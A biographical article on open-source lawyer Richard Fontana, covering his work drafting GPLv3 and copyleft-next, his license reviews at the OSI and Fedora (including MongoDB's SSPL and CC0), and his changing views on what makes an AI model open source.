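# Richard Fontana: open-source lawyer, from GPLv3 to the licensing of AI models

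## Writing copyleft licenses: GPLv3 and copyleft-next, from 2005

Richard Fontana is an American lawyer who specializes in open source software. He was one of three principal authors of version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which the Free Software Foundation published on June 29, 2007. He has spent most of his career at Red Hat, a company that sells Linux-based software, and he sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) from 2013 to 2019. He is now concerned with what a developer has to release, and under what terms, before an AI model counts as open source.

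An open source license is a copyright license that lets anyone use, study, change and share software for any purpose, and that meets the Open Source Definition (OSD), the OSI's list of criteria. Some of these licenses are copyleft, which means that anyone who distributes a modified version must offer it under the same license, with source code. Permissive open source licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, don't have that condition. AI models fit this scheme badly because their most important part, the weights, isn't written by hand. Weights are numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and a developer computes them from training data, such as text or images. People disagree about which of these an open source release must include, and licenses for such releases are already in circulation. Replying to Fontana in *License-discuss Digest, Vol 148, Issue 4*, Winslow (2025)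 wrote that the Linux Foundation intended to submit one of them, OpenMDW, for OSI review.

Fontana studied history at Wesleyan University, computer science at Yale and law at the University of Michigan. In 2005 Eben Moglen hired him as counsel at the Software Freedom Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that gives free legal help to open source projects. Fontana (2018) recalls in *An insider's look at drafting the GPLv3 license* that he had immersed himself in free software for nearly a decade but had "little open source legal experience to speak of". The center's client, the Free Software Foundation, was about to open its main license to public revision, and Moglen hired Fontana largely for that work.

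### Who wrote GPLv3

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, wrote the first two versions of the GPL, in 1989 and 1991. By the time of the revision, version 2 (GPLv2) covered the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system and a large share of all other free software. Lawyers at the big technology companies therefore expected the new version to replace it, and Fontana remembers them scrambling to influence the text.

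Byfield's August 2006 article *The GPLv3 process*, based largely on an interview with Fontana, describes the foundation's four consultation committees, which had more than 130 members in total. One represented major free software projects, another companies that distributed GPL software (many of them large patent holders), a third organizations that used it, and the last what Fontana called the "hacker intelligentsia". Anyone else could comment on the drafts through a website.

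Fontana told Byfield that writing the license involved privileged discussions between Stallman and his lawyers, and that the committees had no part in it. He named Stallman, Moglen and himself as the main writers. David Turner, formerly the foundation's compliance engineer, also contributed to the discussions. The work was close to a full-time job for Fontana, but Stallman, as the client, was "the final arbiter."

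Later accounts differ on Fontana's role in writing GPLv3. The Free Software Foundation's *FSF Releases the GNU General Public License, Version 3* (2007) says that Stallman revised the license and the law center gave legal advice. A 2012 conference biography, FOSDEM's *Richard Fontana*, calls him co-author with Stallman and Moglen, and Datamation, also in 2012, called him a "ghost-writer". These accounts are compatible if the lawyers supplied much of the wording and Stallman decided what went in. Fontana's documented contributions are mostly explanatory. He helped write the rationale documents that accompanied each draft, according to the show notes to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Lawyers Who Wear Fedoras*. In January 2008 he worked with Stallman on a clarification of the word "Program", according to the center's *SFLC Provides Ongoing GPLv3 Legal Support to FSF* (2008). None of these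 accounts ties a particular clause to him, and that is unlikely to change because he considered himself bound by client confidentiality. He later criticized GPLv3, so it should not be read as a statement of his own views.

### What the new clauses do

The Free Software Foundation based its case for a revision more on changes in law than in computing. Its drafters addressed four problems. The phrases quoted here appear in the foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) and remain in the final license.

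The first issue was software patents. A patent holder can stop programmers from using a technique even if they came up with it independently, and GPLv2 gave users only an implied promise that their suppliers would not sue them. Under GPLv3, anyone who distributes a modified version grants recipients a license to the patents needed for the whole work, including the parts the distributor did not write. A company that distributes unmodified copies grants no such license, but section 10 still forbids it to "initiate litigation" claiming that the program infringes a patent. A company that sues anyway risks losing its right to distribute the program.

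GPLv3 also addresses anti-circumvention laws, such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbid people to break the digital locks on films, music and other media. If a company built such a lock out of GPL code, it could in principle invoke these laws against users who modified that code. Section 3 prevents this by stating that no covered work "shall be deemed part of an effective technological" measure under those laws. Companies may still build digital locks from GPLv3 code, but they lose the legal power to stop others from removing them.

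The third problem was the locked-down device, which the foundation called "tivoization" after the TiVo video recorder. A manufacturer puts GPL software in a product and publishes the source, as the license requires, but the hardware runs only the manufacturer's own version. Section 6 requires the manufacturer to provide whatever is "required to install and execute modified versions of a covered work", which may include cryptographic keys. This requirement covers only "User Products", meaning consumer goods and things built into homes, and does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install new software on the device.

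The last problem arose during the drafting, in November 2006, when Microsoft announced an agreement with Novell, which sold a version of Linux called SUSE. Novell would pay Microsoft a share of revenue, and Microsoft would promise not to sue Novell's customers over patents. The promise covered particular copies and lapsed if the customer made or distributed more. The foundation feared that users would have to pay for permission to run free software, so it delayed the third draft for months to respond and added two paragraphs to section 11. Under one, if a company distributes GPLv3 software and promises patent safety to only some recipients, that promise is "automatically extended to all recipients of the covered work". The other forbids a distributor to buy such a selective promise from another software company with payments based on how much it distributes.

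### A first violation under GPLv2 and GPLv3

A less prominent change, to the termination rules, has influenced later practice more than any of these. Suppose a company sells a home router that contains a GPL-covered program and, from March 1, carelessly ships it without offering the source code. On April 1 one of the program's copyright holders writes to complain, the first such notice the company has received from that person. On April 20 the company publishes the source, which brings it into compliance.

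If the program is under GPLv2, the company lost its rights on March 1, because section 4 provides that distribution outside the license's terms "will automatically terminate your rights under this License". The Free Software Foundation's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that this loss is permanent, even if the violator fixes the problem. The company has to ask the copyright holders to restore its license. For one small program that may mean one email, but a typical Linux distribution contains the work of thousands of people, any of whom could refuse or ask for money.

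Under GPLv3 the rights also end on March 1, but section 8 reinstates them permanently if this is the first notice from that copyright holder and the company cures the violation "prior to 30 days after your receipt of the notice". The deadline is May 1, and the company has met it. Its licenses from the other copyright holders, who never sent a notice, are reinstated provisionally on April 20, when the violation stops, and become permanent if those holders send no notice for 60 days, until June 19. A company that violates the license again and gets a second notice from the same holder has no guarantee of reinstatement and must negotiate.

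The foundation added the 30-day rule in the third draft, after requests from what it described as many different members of its community. Version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License, the license of the Firefox browser, later adapted both the 30-day and the 60-day provisions. Fontana noted this in 2012 "with surprise and delight".

GPLv3's cure language had its larger effect through GPLv2. Most of the code that companies worried about, above all the Linux kernel, had stayed on the older license, with its unforgiving rule on violations. *Jumping the licensing shark* (Edge, 2023) quotes the copyleft advocate Bradley Kuhn calling GPLv2 and LGPLv2.1, its sibling for software libraries, the most widely used copyleft licenses in the world. A copyright holder can always promise to be more lenient than the license requires, and in 2017 and 2018 many did. According to Fontana, the Software Freedom Conservancy,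 a nonprofit that enforces copyleft licenses, had published principles urging that violators of GPLv2 get the same chance to cure. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then issued a statement adopting GPLv3's cure language word for word, which more than a hundred kernel developers endorsed. Red Hat then led a series of similar corporate commitments, invited individual developers to join, and announced that it would add the text to the GPLv2 projects it led.

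Each promise binds only the person or company that makes it. In the router example, a GPLv2 violator would recover its rights only from the copyright holders who had signed. In a mailing-list post archived beside Fontana's *OSI submission*, Kuhn also called the industry's interest in these terms an "obsession" and said it rested on the widespread but false belief that most violations are innocent mistakes that companies want to fix. If he is right, the cure clause mainly helps companies that were going to comply anyway, and does little for users who want source code from a company that is stalling.

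### A "lost opportunity"

In his 2018 retrospective, Fontana judged GPLv3 a "lost opportunity" to create a strong copyleft license with broad appeal, and he mainly blamed its complexity. He thought individual developers had come to prefer short licenses they could understand, such as MIT, while companies either shared that preference or found the patent and lockdown provisions too risky. He called it a great irony that the drafters had included some of the features that put these groups off in an attempt to please them.

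He gave several causes. The drafters worked at a time when people treated licenses as the main way to govern a project, and even as a form of private regulation, an ambition he distrusted more in later years. Lawyers for vendors and commercial users proposed sensible improvements that made plain sentences longer, "arguably without net increases in clarity". Programmers reported loopholes, and closing them had the same effect. In response to the Microsoft–Novell deal, which he saw as a short-term political crisis, the drafters added permanent conditions to the patent section, and after 2007 these did little except burden conscientious companies. He also faulted the style, which in places parodied the legalese of ordinary software licenses.

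The changes in the third draft partly bear him out. On September 15, 2006, ten maintainers of the Linux kernel had rejected the second draft. In *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3*, Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues (2006) made three objections. First, the lockdown clauses restricted how people could use the software, which the maintainers opposed on principle, and in practice the clauses kept catching harmless uses of encryption. Second, a section that let developers attach extra terms made the license a "pick and choose soup of possible restrictions". Third, a company might put its entire patent portfolio at risk just by hosting a GPLv3 program on its website. The maintainers saw no serious defect in GPLv2 and predicted the "Balkanisation" of open source into incompatible camps.

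The drafters made concessions on each point in the next draft, whether or not the maintainers' statement was the reason. They confined the lockdown rule to User Products, which required a new definition, partly copied from a US consumer warranty statute. They limited the patent license to companies that modify the program, which required definitions of "contributor" and "contribution" and a compensating rule on lawsuits. These changes fit Fontana's description of a process in which every concession adds text. But public comment also shortened GPLv3 in places, as the drafters removed the most disputed categories of extra terms and replaced an intricate passage about encryption keys with a simpler one.

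The Free Software Foundation's *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006) conceded that the changes had made the license more complex, but put the protection of users' freedom ahead of simplicity and invited anyone who could protect that freedom in fewer words to show how. The foundation's argument about locked devices is hard to answer, because a right to modify software means little to someone whose hardware will not run the modified version. The maintainers replied that a software license is the wrong place to settle a political question about hardware. The foundation's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* argued that Microsoft's lawyers would avoid the mistakes they had made in the Novell patent deal if they attempted another, and that the license had to prevent another. Fontana judged that the clause served little purpose after 2007, but this does not quite refute the foundation's argument, since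 the clause may have deterred such deals. Even so, the foundation had admitted in March 2007 that customers did not seem to be choosing Novell for its patent protection.

As for the predicted Balkanisation, Fontana reported in 2018 that it had not happened. GPLv2 and GPLv3 programs sat side by side in the same Linux systems without trouble, partly because they were separate programs and partly because most GPLv2 projects allowed "any later version". He also conceded the maintainers' other point in effect: most projects that predated GPLv3 never moved to it, and the kernel is still on version 2. (He distrusted statistics on license adoption and warned that working at Red Hat skewed his own impressions.)

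### copyleft-next

Fontana had begun to act on this criticism well before he published it. In the first half of 2012, by then at Red Hat, he gave talks on whether the GPL was in decline. According to Datamation, he concluded in one of them that any decline "must be very slight", but suspected that GPLv3's complexity was its main cause. He argued that GPLv2 had also been hard to read, but that Stallman and the foundation used to spend a great deal of time online explaining it to developers, while lawyers had taken over that job for GPLv3.

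That summer he put an edited version of GPLv3 online as GPL.next, soon renamed copyleft-next. He insisted that it was a personal project with no connection to Red Hat, and told Datamation that it was "just a toy research project", started mostly to learn the version-control program Git. The press called it a fork of the GPL, a rival version split off from the original. Varghese (2012), in *Richard Fontana blows hot and cold on GPLv3 fork*, reported that confusion over whether the project was a fork had led Kuhn to dissociate himself from it.

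The early work on copyleft-next was mostly deletion. In *Update 2012-08-02*, Fontana (2012) told the project's mailing list that he had replaced GPLv3's sequence of automatic termination, provisional reinstatement and permanent reinstatement with a simple 30-day cure period. In version 0.3.1, released on April 29, 2016 and reproduced in SPDX's *copyleft-next 0.3.1* (2016), a violator's rights end "unless You cure such noncompliance within thirty days after becoming aware of it". The router company would be safe here too, provided it first learned of its mistake from the letter of April 1. The shorter wording changes the outcome in other cases. A repeat offender gets a new 30 days each time, which GPLv3 does not guarantee. A company that has knowingly broken the terms for two months has missed the deadline, whereas GPLv3 would still let it cure the violation after a first notice.

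Version 0.3.1 of copyleft-next omits much of what GPLv3 had added. It has no section on anti-circumvention law, no duty to hand over installation keys and no counterpart to the two Microsoft–Novell paragraphs. It keeps an express patent license and ends the rights of anyone who starts a patent suit over the work. Fontana wrote copyleft in fewer words largely by giving up protections that the foundation thought essential, so the license is not the demonstration that the 2006 rationale had asked for.

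He also added two ideas that came from his own project. The copyleft conditions expire fifteen years after a work's first distribution, so code released in April 2016 becomes in effect permissively licensed in April 2031. And if a copyright holder offers to sell the same code under a proprietary license, the copyleft conditions no longer apply to anyone else. This second provision is aimed at companies that use copyleft to push customers toward a paid license, and it puts the company and its users on an equal footing.

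The work then stalled, most likely because it was a spare-time project with no institution behind it. In July 2014 Fontana told the list that a recording of one of his old talks had made him keen to resume drafting, and admitted that he had thought he was already doing so some time before. He did not seek the OSI's approval for the license while he sat on its board, because he thought that would be inappropriate, and he raised the idea with the list only in 2021. The Linux kernel's guidance, of which Google's *copyleft-next-0.3.1* is a copy, does allow the license for kernel code, preferably as an alternative alongside GPLv2.

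In mid-2025 Fontana revived the project with Kuhn, who had left it thirteen years earlier and now became its joint editor-in-chief. The mailing-list archive dates their announcement to June 29, the eighteenth anniversary of GPLv3's release, while FOSS Force's *Copyleft-Next Building the NextGen Copyleft License* gives June 30. Fontana and Kuhn (2025), in *What's next?*, described the original as an "experimental hobby" and the new version as a serious professional effort, arguing that strong copyleft needs a new approach at least once in a generation. The Software Freedom Conservancy now hosts the project and lets Kuhn, who works there, spend at least four hours a week on it, though both editors take part in a personal capacity.

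One reader of FOSS Force, signing as "maddog", objected that age is no reason to replace a license, and noted that only projects with a single copyright holder may be able to adopt a new one, which is largely why the kernel never left GPLv2. At the relaunch the editors had not decided whether copyleft-next needs an organization as its official steward, and the conservancy took no position on filling that role. The latest numbered release still appears to be 0.3.1, from April 2016.

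## Judging licenses at Red Hat, the Open Source Initiative and Fedora, from 2008

Since 2008, Fontana has mostly judged licenses that other people wrote, and writing licenses has been a small part of his career. He has judged them for his employers, for the OSI, and for Fedora, the community Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors.

### Posts and titles

Red Hat hired Fontana from the Software Freedom Law Center as Open Source Licensing and Patent Counsel. Internet News' *Red Hat Expands Legal Firepower* (2008) dates the announcement to March 5, 2008. His *Individual Member Profile* at the OpenStack Foundation, which oversaw open source cloud software, gives his starting date as February 25. Red Hat said he would help manage licensing matters, assist with patents and act as a liaison with the open source community.

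In 2014 he left Red Hat for Hewlett-Packard, where he was Senior Director and Associate General Counsel on the cloud and open source legal team. According to the OpenStack profile, he held that job from September 2, 2014 to February 16, 2015, and returned to Red Hat a week later. His title there became Senior Commercial Counsel, and *Red Hat Research Quarterly* credits him with founding the company's Technology and Open Source legal team.

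Sources disagree about whether Fontana now works for Red Hat or for IBM, which has owned Red Hat since 2019. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reported that IBM absorbed Red Hat's legal department in early 2026 and that Fontana now works directly for IBM. His early 2026 biography for FOSDEM has "Red Hat" struck out, followed by "IBM supporting Red Hat", but an article from June 2026 still calls him Red Hat's principal commercial counsel. Most likely he does much the same work for the same engineers under a new employer.

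### What an open source lawyer does for engineers

Most of this work is confidential advice, but the typical questions are well known. When an engineer wants to add a library to a product, the lawyer reads the library's license to see whether the company can ship it and on what conditions. Sometimes two acceptable licenses conflict. For example, the Free Software Foundation considers Apache 2.0 incompatible with GPLv2, so a developer may not be able to combine code under those two licenses in one program. The lawyer also checks whether publishing code gives away rights in the company's own patents, and whether using someone else's code could lead to a patent lawsuit.

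Contributor terms set the rights a project receives from the people who send it code. Fedora's packagers, for example, seldom attach a license to their spec files, the instructions for building packages. When they don't, Fedora's contributor agreement makes the files available under the MIT license.

Fontana did this kind of work for developers on OpenStack and, according to Brockmeier, for people working on Ansible and Foreman, two tools for managing servers. In 2012 he also represented Red Hat on the committee that drafted the OpenStack Foundation's bylaws.

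### How the OSI reviews a license

Fontana sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) from 2013 to 2019 as a director elected by the members, and chaired its license review committee, according to a 2019 conference biography. The OSI's decisions have a wider effect than those of a company's lawyer, who decides only what that company will use, because many people treat OSI approval as the test of whether a license is open source.

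Anyone can submit a license by sending it to OSI's public mailing list, license-review. The current rules, in OSI's *The License Review process* (2006, last revised in 2024), require the submitter to affirm that the license meets the OSD. For a new license, the submitter must also explain what gap it fills, compare it with the most similar approved licenses and describe any legal review it has had. List members then discuss it, normally for 60 days. The text can't change during that time, so a submitter who wants to fix a problem must withdraw the license and submit a new version. The license committee then judges whether the discussion has reached a consensus, its chair makes a recommendation, and the board votes, so no director can approve or reject a license alone.

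The rules are less strict for "legacy" licenses, which more than twenty unrelated projects have used for at least five years. The OSI reviews these licenses as written and considers how people have commonly understood them.

Parts of this procedure date from Fontana's time. He circulated a draft decision process in December 2018, and in *Proposed license decision process* (2019) he announced that the board had adopted it. The process set the 60-day period, with 30 days for a revised version. The OSI could approve a license, reject it, defer the decision for another 30 days of discussion, or withhold approval if the license needed reworking and the submitter seemed willing to do it.

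His committee was already making such distinctions that December. According to OSI's *December 2018 License-Review List Summary*, the committee rejected the YetiForce Public License 3.0 but only withheld approval from the Convertible Free Software License 1.1, pending a redraft. Carlo Piana, a list member, had objected that the Convertible license discriminated by giving the original authors special relicensing rights.

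The 2019 process also put the approval criteria in writing. A license had to both conform to the OSD and guarantee "software freedom". Fontana was probably referring to this reform in his 2025 board candidate statement, which listed a revised statement of approval criteria among his achievements as a director.

The second criterion lets reviewers stop a license that technically satisfies the OSD but defeats its purpose, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict. Under the current rules, a consensus on the list can justify rejection even if nobody can name the part of the OSD that the license fails. That gives the people who post there a lot of influence, and the OSI has conceded that the discussion did not appear to represent all points of view on licensing. It responded by creating a board committee to evaluate the comments and appointing more moderators.

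### MongoDB's Server Side Public License

The most contested submission of Fontana's last year on the board was the Server Side Public License (SSPL), from the database company MongoDB. MongoDB's co-founder Eliot Horowitz submitted it on October 16, 2018. The SSPL is a modified version of the Affero GPL (AGPLv3), a relative of GPLv3 for software that people use over a network. Under the AGPLv3, a company that modifies a program and runs it as a service must offer users the modified source code.

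The SSPL went much further than the AGPLv3. Suppose a company rents out access to a MongoDB database and runs it with its own monitoring software and someone else's backup program. Under the AGPLv3, it owes its users at most the source code of its version of the database. Section 13 of the SSPL would also require it to publish the monitoring and backup software under the SSPL. If the backup program's author had released it under GPLv3, the company would have no right to release it under the SSPL.

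Fontana replied the same day, from a personal address, in a message headed *Approval* (2018). He said he had not yet thought much about the license, but he identified item 9 of the OSD as the main issue. That item forbids a license to restrict other software distributed with the licensed program. Horowitz had argued that the SSPL imposed only conditions on other software, not restrictions, but Fontana doubted that the distinction mattered. He agreed with Horowitz that a duty to share source code does not violate item 9 merely because it covers software that isn't linked to the program.

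The OSI still had to decide how far beyond the AGPLv3 a license could go before it broke item 9, because the item's wording could not settle the question. Fontana thought the OSI clearly meant item 9 to be read consistently with how the Free Software Foundation and the wider community interpreted the GPL family. The SSPL went well beyond that interpretation. He remarked that it came close to what many companies had once, in his view wrongly, taken the AGPLv3 to be.

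He also raised two practical problems. Section 13 used ambiguous terms, and MongoDB had removed a provision that made the AGPLv3 compatible with GPLv3. Since companies now build services from software under many different licenses, he expected such incompatibilities to matter more than usual.

MongoDB submitted a second version in November, and Fontana circulated it from his OSI address. Horowitz argued that combining services over a network had become equivalent to linking programs together, so copyleft should apply there too. The discussion went badly for the company, though the license had some supporters. Piana thought the terms so unclear that most users would have to buy a proprietary license, and called the SSPL "the dual licensing paradigm on steroids". Lawrence Rosen saw flaws in its definitions but favored approving it as an experimental license. Greg Luck of the software company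 Hazelcast argued that even the AGPL did too little to stop cloud providers from reselling other people's work.

In January 2019 Red Hat dropped MongoDB over the license, a decision that Packt Hub's *MongoDB withdraws controversial Server Side Public License* (2019) called "a critical blow". Fontana was then chairing the OSI's review of a license his employer had rejected. His own message contains legal argument but no verdict, and nothing in the record ties him to Red Hat's decision.

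On March 9 Horowitz (2019) withdrew the SSPL. He still believed that it complied with the OSD, but accepted that the necessary community consensus did not appear to exist. Berkus (2019), a list member with reservations about the license, was "very disappointed" by the withdrawal. The board never voted, so Fontana's question about the limits of item 9 got no formal answer. The OSI answers it indirectly in its current standards, which require that a new license be possible to comply with and give the SSPL as an example of one that nobody could comply with.

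### Fedora's license categories

Fontana did not consider OSI approval sufficient. In *Toward Community-Oriented, Public & Transparent Copyleft Policy Planning* (2018), Kuhn credits him with the name "Rule of Three" for the practice of treating a license with suspicion until three community bodies, including the OSI, had accepted it. Fedora also judges licenses itself, including hundreds that neither the OSI nor the Free Software Foundation (FSF) ever considered. For much of its early history, Fedora deferred heavily to the FSF and was more skeptical of the OSI.

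Fedora sorts licenses by the kind of material they may cover. The table summarizes the categories in Fedora's *License Approval*.

| Status | May cover | Difference from the standard for code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| allowed | Anything, including code | None |
| allowed-documentation | Documentation | Mostly licenses that meet the full standard but seem designed for documentation; also some Creative Commons licenses and the GNU Free Documentation License |
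| allowed-content | Images, audio, data sets, standards documents and similar files | May forbid modification and may exclude patent rights |
| allowed-fonts | Fonts | May include a nominal ban on selling the font by itself |
| allowed-firmware | Firmware that hardware needs to run | May forbid modification and limit use to particular hardware |

Everything else is "not-allowed", including the SSPL. The content category also includes the files that hold an AI model's trained weights. Under its fonts rule, Fedora treats a ban on selling a font by itself as nominal because a seller can arguably get around it by bundling the font with a trivial program.

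To get a ruling, a packager opens an issue in a public repository and supplies the text of the license and the name of the package that needs it. The Fedora Council, the project's governing body, formally has the final say, but it normally delegates the decision to open source specialists on Red Hat's legal team. They ask whether the license provides software freedom and whether it burdens users in ways that conflict with "evolving community norms and traditions".

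### The CC0 decision

CC0 is a Creative Commons document for people who want to give up their copyright entirely, and it includes a fallback license for countries where the law doesn't let them. Fedora had long accepted it for code and content, but in July 2022 Fontana (2022) announced on Fedora's legal mailing list that the project planned to stop accepting it for code.

He objected to a single clause, under which the author's patent rights are not "waived, abandoned, surrendered, licensed or otherwise affected". He wrote that a consensus had long been building that a license ruling out any patent permission could not count as free or open source. He saw no problem with the same clause reserving trademarks.

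Many accepted licenses, including MIT, don't mention patents, but CC0 is worse for users because it expressly keeps the author's patent rights. Suppose a company holds a patent on a compression method, publishes a program that uses it, and later sues the program's users. Under MIT, the users can argue that permission to use the software "without restriction" included the patent, but under CC0 they can't. Fontana pointed readers of the news site LWN to an article by his colleague Scott Peterson on the patent license in MIT.

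He thought the missing patent license mattered much less for content. A program can infringe a patent on a method by carrying it out, but a picture or sound file rarely carries out anything. Fedora had also recently approved another license with a similar clause, the Open Database License, for content only. The distinction let many files keep using CC0. Fedora treats the files that describe applications for software catalogs as content, and a reader commenting on LWN's *Fedora to disallow CC0-licensed code* (2022) found 408 search results for CC0 declarations in such files in Debian, another Linux distribution.

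Another LWN reader, signing as "epa", objected to the patent reasoning because most patent threats come from strangers, and a promise from an author who owns no patents does nothing about those. This is true, and it limits what the new rule can achieve. But a copyright holder can only promise not to enforce its own patents, and CC0 leaves that promise out. Fontana told LWN's readers that he had no particular software in mind, so he was not responding to a known case of harm.

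Fedora's packagers were more worried about the consequences. In August Fabio Valentini counted 22 packages written in the programming language Rust and licensed under CC0. He asked whether a package already in Fedora could still be updated if it came to depend on new CC0 code. He called the change "a serious roadblock" to getting current software, including security fixes, to users, and complained that Fontana had announced it on an obscure list. Fontana reposted the announcement to the main developers' list and noted with some surprise that the technology press had already reported it. He said Fedora did not intend to cause significant hardship and would probably need exceptions, some temporary and some for particular cases, but should avoid accepting new packages with CC0 code.

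Another contributor objected that Fedora had spent years telling projects with vague public-domain notices to adopt CC0 instead. Fontana confirmed this and said he had also advocated CC0, probably more than ten years earlier. He thought Fedora should consider this when deciding how to implement the change. For authors who wanted a replacement, he suggested MIT No Attribution, a version of the MIT license that doesn't require keeping the copyright notice.

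The reply shows that, as with the SSPL, he began with the words of a clause and tested them against what the free software community had come to expect. The burden on packagers then affected how Fedora would apply the decision, but not the decision itself. The weak point of this method is its reliance on the community's expectations. CC0's wording had not changed since he recommended it, and he asserted a new consensus in his announcement without documenting it. Fedora's policy openly allows for such shifts, so a project choosing a license can't rely on today's approval lasting.

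Fedora now bars CC0 code from newly added packages and records exceptions for some older ones. In August 2023 the maintainer of Anarch, a CC0 game whose author had separately waived all patent rights, asked whether it could stay. Fontana (2023) told him to submit it for review and said it might be acceptable. That November the project added the password-hashing program argon2 as a known exception, according to Fedora's *CC0-1.0.toml*. In February 2024 Daniel Berrangé (2024) advised a contributor that a CC0 Perl library could not enter Fedora because it was new.

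Fedora has applied the same patent standard to other licenses. Its *Not-Allowed Licenses* lists BSD-3-Clause-Clear because of the license's patent language. Two wireless drivers in the Linux kernel use that license. Fedora still ships them, though it acknowledges that they are not open source and in principle conflict with GPLv2.

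## What makes an AI model open source: his position from 2023 to 2026

Fedora treats an AI model's weights as content, so it can in principle ship them under a license that forbids modification. Red Hat faces a harder question, because it sells products that contain AI models and has to decide when it may call a model open source. Fontana has spoken on this both for the company and for himself, and his emphasis has changed.

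### AI comes to Red Hat

In November 2023 Red Hat announced the general release of Ansible Lightspeed, a service that uses an IBM model to write code for the server-management tool Ansible. The model was trained on code that Ansible users had shared. Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, said in SiliconANGLE's *How the open-source world is wrestling with security and licensing issues* (2024) that the company had expected a better outcome from paying attention to the licenses on that code. Red Hat later built Granite, IBM's family of language models, into a version of its Linux system for AI work.

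Fontana and Sanjay Arora, who leads AI work at Red Hat Research, wrote an article for the August 2023 issue of Red Hat Research Quarterly on what generative AI is, what people can use it for and whether they can trust it.

Open source developers were also asking about code they had written with AI tools. In *AI-assisted development and open source*, Red Hat says they should disclose substantial AI contributions, for instance with an "Assisted-by" line in the project's history, but needn't mention an autocompleted variable name. A file that comes entirely from an AI tool may have no copyright, so a copyright notice on it may be inappropriate until people have reworked it. Many projects require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Red Hat thinks a careful developer can do so for AI-assisted code, though it respects projects that ban such code.

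Red Hat answered the charge that AI models are "plagiarism machines" by saying it had seen no credible evidence that widely used tools systematically copy enough of their training data to raise copyright concerns. It accepted that these tools sometimes copy and acknowledged its own commercial interest in AI's success.

### What corresponds to source code

Open source licenses permit things that copyright would otherwise forbid, but it isn't settled whether copyright covers model weights. Michael Dolan, who runs legal programs at the Linux Foundation, argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. Fontana is less worried about this, and told TechTarget that it is "fairly straightforward" to apply the terms of permissive licenses to models. That seems right for licenses that ask for almost nothing in return, because little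 is lost if the permission turns out to be unnecessary. Whether copyright applies would matter more for a license that tries to restrict what people do with the weights.

A model's source code is harder to define. The OSD requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, which for ordinary software is the text that programmers write. Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing weights a little further on new examples, and they can do that without the original training data. But someone who wants to know what the model learned from, or to rebuild it without certain material, does need that data.

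The free software community had argued about such cases for decades. A longtime Debian contributor signing as "hartmans" recalled, in the discussion under the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information*, that Debian had sometimes accepted binary machine code as the preferred form when the original source was lost. Debian also asks whether the original author keeps an advantage over everyone else. A developer who withholds training data usually does, since nobody else can retrain the model from scratch. But few people could afford to retrain a large model even with the data.

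### What OSAID requires

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. For an AI system to qualify, its developer has to release the weights, the code and what the OSI calls "data information".

- **Weights:** They must be freely available to everyone. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* prescribes no legal mechanism for this and allows that weights may be "free by their nature", which avoids the copyright question.
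- **Code:** The developer must publish the code that trained the system and, in the summary by the OSPO Alliance (2025), the code that created the dataset.
- **Data information:** The developer must give a complete list of the training data, and the dataset itself "when allowed". The description has to be good enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

In explaining its definition, the Open Source Initiative argued that training data "does not equate to a software source code" because researchers don't necessarily use it to modify a trained model. It also had a copyright argument, which a contributor set out in the Open Source Initiative's discussion of the draft. EU law lets developers copy protected works to train AI under certain conditions, but not republish them. If a developer trained a model on public web pages whose owners had reserved their rights but had not opted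 out of AI training, the training would be lawful but posting the pages would not. A rule that required developers to publish their data would exclude this model, even if its developer had named the exact version of every page so that others could collect the same set.

Developers also could not easily avoid the problem by using only public domain works, because the public domain differs between countries. The contributor noted that the earliest version of Mickey Mouse is now free to use in the United States but still under copyright in Germany.

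This is a good explanation of why some developers can't publish their data, but it doesn't show that a model without its data deserves the same name as software whose users receive everything. Kuhn, Fontana's co-editor on copyleft-next, thinks OSAID concedes too much because the public can't reproduce the system without the data. He and Fontana campaigned in 2025 to have OSAID repealed. Another participant in the OSI's discussion, whose AGPL code was in several models' training data, asked why people who only want to use and modify a model need the OSI's label.

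### From "highly impractical" to "strong arguments"

In November 2024, within weeks of OSAID's release, Fontana told a panel at a Linux Foundation members' meeting that the AI equivalent of source code was unclear. Vaughan-Nichols reports in *Red Hat's take on open-source AI* that Fontana called a requirement for open training data "highly impractical" for large language models and said that open source AI might be a "utopian aim at this stage". He also warned that developers who disclosed details of their data made themselves targets for lawsuits. He thought the OSD had worked because it "set a floor, not a ceiling", and that a definition for AI should start with clear licensing.

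In early 2025, Red Hat adopted a minimum standard of this kind for open source AI in a post by Wright. It requires weights under an open source license, combined with open source software components, but doesn't cover data. Wright argued that training data alone can't serve as source code, because it is so vast, any one item has only a "tenuous and indirect connection" to the model's behavior, and most improvements start from the weights. He called the minimum a starting point and said it was not an attempt at a formal definition.

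Opinions within Red Hat differed. In *What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), Erik Erlandson, the company's AI and data science lead, argued that open weights don't fully deliver transparency or reproducibility, and that publishing the data and training code would let everyone audit a model for bias and safety. Jason Brooks, of Red Hat's open source program office, replied in effect that only a very large organization can retrain a language model, whereas anyone with a laptop can rebuild the Linux kernel.

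Fontana was more critical at a conference in Ghent in February 2026, speaking for himself. As Brockmeier reported, he said that AI developers use the word "open" constantly and "meaninglessly", usually for any publicly available model, and he called this openwashing. Considered as software, these models don't meet the accepted definition of open source, because their developers publish no source code, "in this case training data", and often no information about the data either.

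When an audience member asked about OSAID, he said it was too complicated and impractical, and that its "big compromise" had pleased nobody. It tried to deal with undisclosed training data but had "kind of a hole in it", by which he presumably meant the exception for data that a developer can't share. He called the definition "sort of pointless, frankly" and suggested that imitating the OSD might be the wrong approach for AI, though he said he would have to think about that more.

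In June 2026 Fontana, Red Hat's principal commercial counsel, told TechTarget that he saw a consensus in the open source community that a model's weights, at a minimum, must have a genuine open source license. He added that "there continue to be strong arguments" for treating training data as the analogue of source code.

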